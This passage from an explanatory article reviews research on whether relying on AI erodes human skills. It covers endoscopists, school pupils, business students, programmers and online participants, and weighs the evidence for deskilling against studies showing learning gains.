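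A film can't show that the process is likely, and Judge and Stanton chose their endings mainly for comedy and drama. The Sci-fi Interfaces reviewer suspects that the world seems to be getting stupider partly because of availability bias, the tendency to think something is common when examples come easily to mind. A well-known film can add to this bias by supplying vivid examples, whether or not anything is declining. To find out whether AI is weakening people's abilities, researchers have to test what people can do without it, before and after they come to rely on it.

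## Do studies show people losing abilities to AI?

Studies show fairly clearly that people who let AI do their practice learn less. The evidence that AI erodes skills people already have is thinner, and no study has measured a whole society losing abilities because of it.

The research is mostly about *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task, such as remembering or reasoning, to an outside aid. People did this long before AI. A shopping list, for example, does no harm as long as the shopper has it at the store.

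### Have doctors become worse at finding growths?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using AI to flag possible growths. They counted how often the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

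A before-and-after comparison can't settle the cause, because other changes over the same period could also have lowered the rate. The review mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients. In the Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), endoscopists found sizeable polyps in 56% of patients who came for a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. A clinic that saw fewer check-up patients would therefore find fewer polyps even if its doctors were as good as ever.

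The mix of patients would have to change a lot to explain the decline, though. At the Norwegian rates, 22 of every 100 patients would have to switch from the first group to the second to lower the detection rate by six points. The Polish decline also remained after statistical adjustment for other factors. So a real loss of skill is plausible, but the study needed a comparison group of similar doctors who never got the AI to show it.

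Pedersen and colleagues compared how often 13 endoscopists found polyps before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures, respectively. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

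Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish loss may have been temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on AI much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss either. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the group had gained about 17 months of experience since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss. The doctors also judged polyp size by eye, and the trial didn't count laboratory-confirmed adenomas.

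*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better colonoscopies later. This is weak evidence, because the study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists.

### Do students learn less when AI does the practice?

The evidence on failure to acquire skill is stronger, partly because some of it comes from randomised experiments. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, which had placed most of them in classes at random. In four maths sessions, each class practised with one of three aids:

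- a plain chatbot built on GPT-4
- a tutoring version, which had the teachers' solutions and gave hints without revealing the answer
- notes and a textbook only

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils with only their textbooks, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. Then everyone took an exam without any help. The plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, or about 27 marks out of 100 instead of 32. The tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

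The plain chatbot gave wrong answers about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils learned less mainly because they used it as a crutch. The pupils didn't notice that they had learned less. The experiment's main weakness is that the exam came right after the practice, so it doesn't show what pupils remembered a week later.

Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* tested students after a longer delay. The trial randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a short presentation about AI either with ChatGPT or without any AI. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the other group got 68.5%. The ChatGPT group had studied for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group, and adjusting for study time removed about 40% of the gap in scores.

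Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though similar numbers dropped out of each group. Each student had prepared one topic but the test covered all of them, which makes the difference in scores harder to interpret. The trial also can't confirm Barcaui's argument that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, because nobody tested the students when they finished studying. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with.

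The largest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), covers a much longer period, using up to 30 months of school records on 26,811 pupils in one county in central China. It compared how pupils' scores changed after they started using AI with how scores changed among pupils who never used it. This is better than the Polish design because a harder exam or a bad winter would have affected both groups.

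Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were up 18% and they finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were down 20%. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24% lower on the senior high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

How pupils used AI seems to have mattered. About four-fifths of established users finished their homework faster than pupils without AI normally could and got high marks for it, but then did badly in exams. This suggests the AI was doing their homework. Users who spent the same amount of time on homework as everyone else also got about the same exam results. Pupils who reported using AI for five hours a week or more lost 30%, compared with 5% for those who reported an hour or less.

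The study's main weakness is that pupils chose whether to use AI. Someone who loses interest in school might start using it and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fell this far among pupils without AI. That is a good answer, but the size of the effect is still puzzling, because the time saved on homework was only 5–6% of a pupil's weekly study time. The researchers suggest that pupils were also outsourcing other schoolwork and getting less out of their lessons. The study also relies on pupils' own reports of when they started using AI.

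### Are programmers learning less at work?

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The gap is about 15 percentage points, although the paper and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, both give it as 17%. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either.

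The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. This is worrying because people need that skill to check code an AI has written.

Here too, the results varied with how people used the AI. Four programmers who had it write all their code finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came immediately after the tasks.

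In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the comparison group used AI even though they weren't supposed to, and the researchers eventually relied on screen recordings to prevent this. Barcaui didn't have this check, and if some of the students in the group without AI used ChatGPT, the measured gap was probably too small.

### Do people stop trying?

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, particularly when they were confident in it. These are self-reports, and the Turkish pupils show how badly people can judge AI's effects on themselves. Less effort also doesn't necessarily mean less ability. Checking a routine email takes less thought than writing one, but most people could still write it.

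In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured effort more directly. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments with fractions or reading questions. About half of the participants could get answers from GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three questions. Everyone could skip a question at any time. The table shows the results for those last three questions.

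| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group / no AI) | Skipped (AI group / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Liu and colleagues' first experiment was flawed because it excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those who passed the threshold with the AI's help. To fix this, they tested everyone beforehand in the second experiment, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be chance.

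In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that hints are harmless.

These results probably reflect practice and motivation more than lost ability, since people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The group without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems unaided. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people lost no money by skipping problems, and some may have been annoyed at losing the AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours. It would matter much more if it built up with daily use, but the experiments were too short to test that.

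### What is the evidence on the other side?

AI can also help people learn. Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, maths scores rose by 17% with help written by ChatGPT and by 1.85% with no help.

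The meta-analyses, which pool many studies, are also fairly encouraging. According to Strömberg and colleagues, one by Wang and Fan (2025) found positive average effects, with no significant difference between science and language courses. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* also found that the effects didn't vary significantly with discipline, study length or model version.

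These results don't really contradict the Chinese study, which covered teenagers who picked their own tools and wanted to finish their homework. An experiment with a well-designed tutor shows what AI can do for a student who uses it to learn. Students with Bastani's tutor did far better in practice and avoided the harm, but they scored no higher on the exam than the textbook group. Outside a supervised classroom, a pupil who is tired of hints can also open an ordinary chatbot.

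Workers don't always get worse without AI, either. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it. But Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI acted as an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, who could do more data science with it but didn't keep the ability when they lost access. These consultants were in a sense dependent on AI, but they hadn't been deskilled, since they couldn't do the work before.

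A different objection is that people drop old skills because they are learning more useful ones. Software engineers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported reading documentation less and learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, while getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. That could be a sensible trade, as it was when people stopped weaving by hand.

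The survey measures what programmers think they are learning, though, and according to the survey it is unclear what engineers now learn beyond working better with AI. The trade also works only if the new skill doesn't depend on the old one. Directing an AI agent well may require the ability to recognise bad code, and Shen and Tamkin's AI-assisted programmers fell furthest behind in debugging.

### How far are these results from the films?

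The experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks, and the Chinese records cover two and a half years, while the decline in both films takes centuries. None of the studies tests whether abilities decline from one generation to the next, and none measures physical decline.

Strömberg and colleagues come closest to measuring a decline across a population. They estimate that by June 2025 AI had lowered the average exam score of all pupils in the county by 9.9%, up from 3.4% over the previous two school years. Most of the increase came from more pupils starting to use AI, which can't continue once they all do. If every pupil used AI and lost 20%, the average would be 20% lower, and it would fall further only if the loss per pupil grew. So far that loss seems to be shrinking. Five months after starting to use AI, pupils were about 25% behind in early 2023 but 16% behind in June 2025, perhaps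 because pupils or teachers had adapted.

Lower exam scores also don't show that a society is losing its know-how, and none of these studies measured how many people can still do the jobs that society depends on. The Polish endoscopists may have become worse at spotting adenomas, but Poland still had people who could perform colonoscopies.

Little is also known about whether people regain abilities they have lost to AI. The Norwegian trial followed doctors after they stopped using AI, but they hadn't clearly lost any skill, so there was no recovery to observe. Nobody has tested whether the Chinese pupils would catch up if they went back to doing their own homework, or how long it would take. The captain in *WALL-E* quickly learns what he needs, but there is no evidence on whether real people who have relied on AI for years could do the same.

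Elon University's survey of 386 experts, which includes a warning of "superstupidity", is a collection of opinions about where AI might lead. Some of those opinions may turn out to be right, but they don't fill these gaps, and asking more experts wouldn't show whether people are losing abilities.
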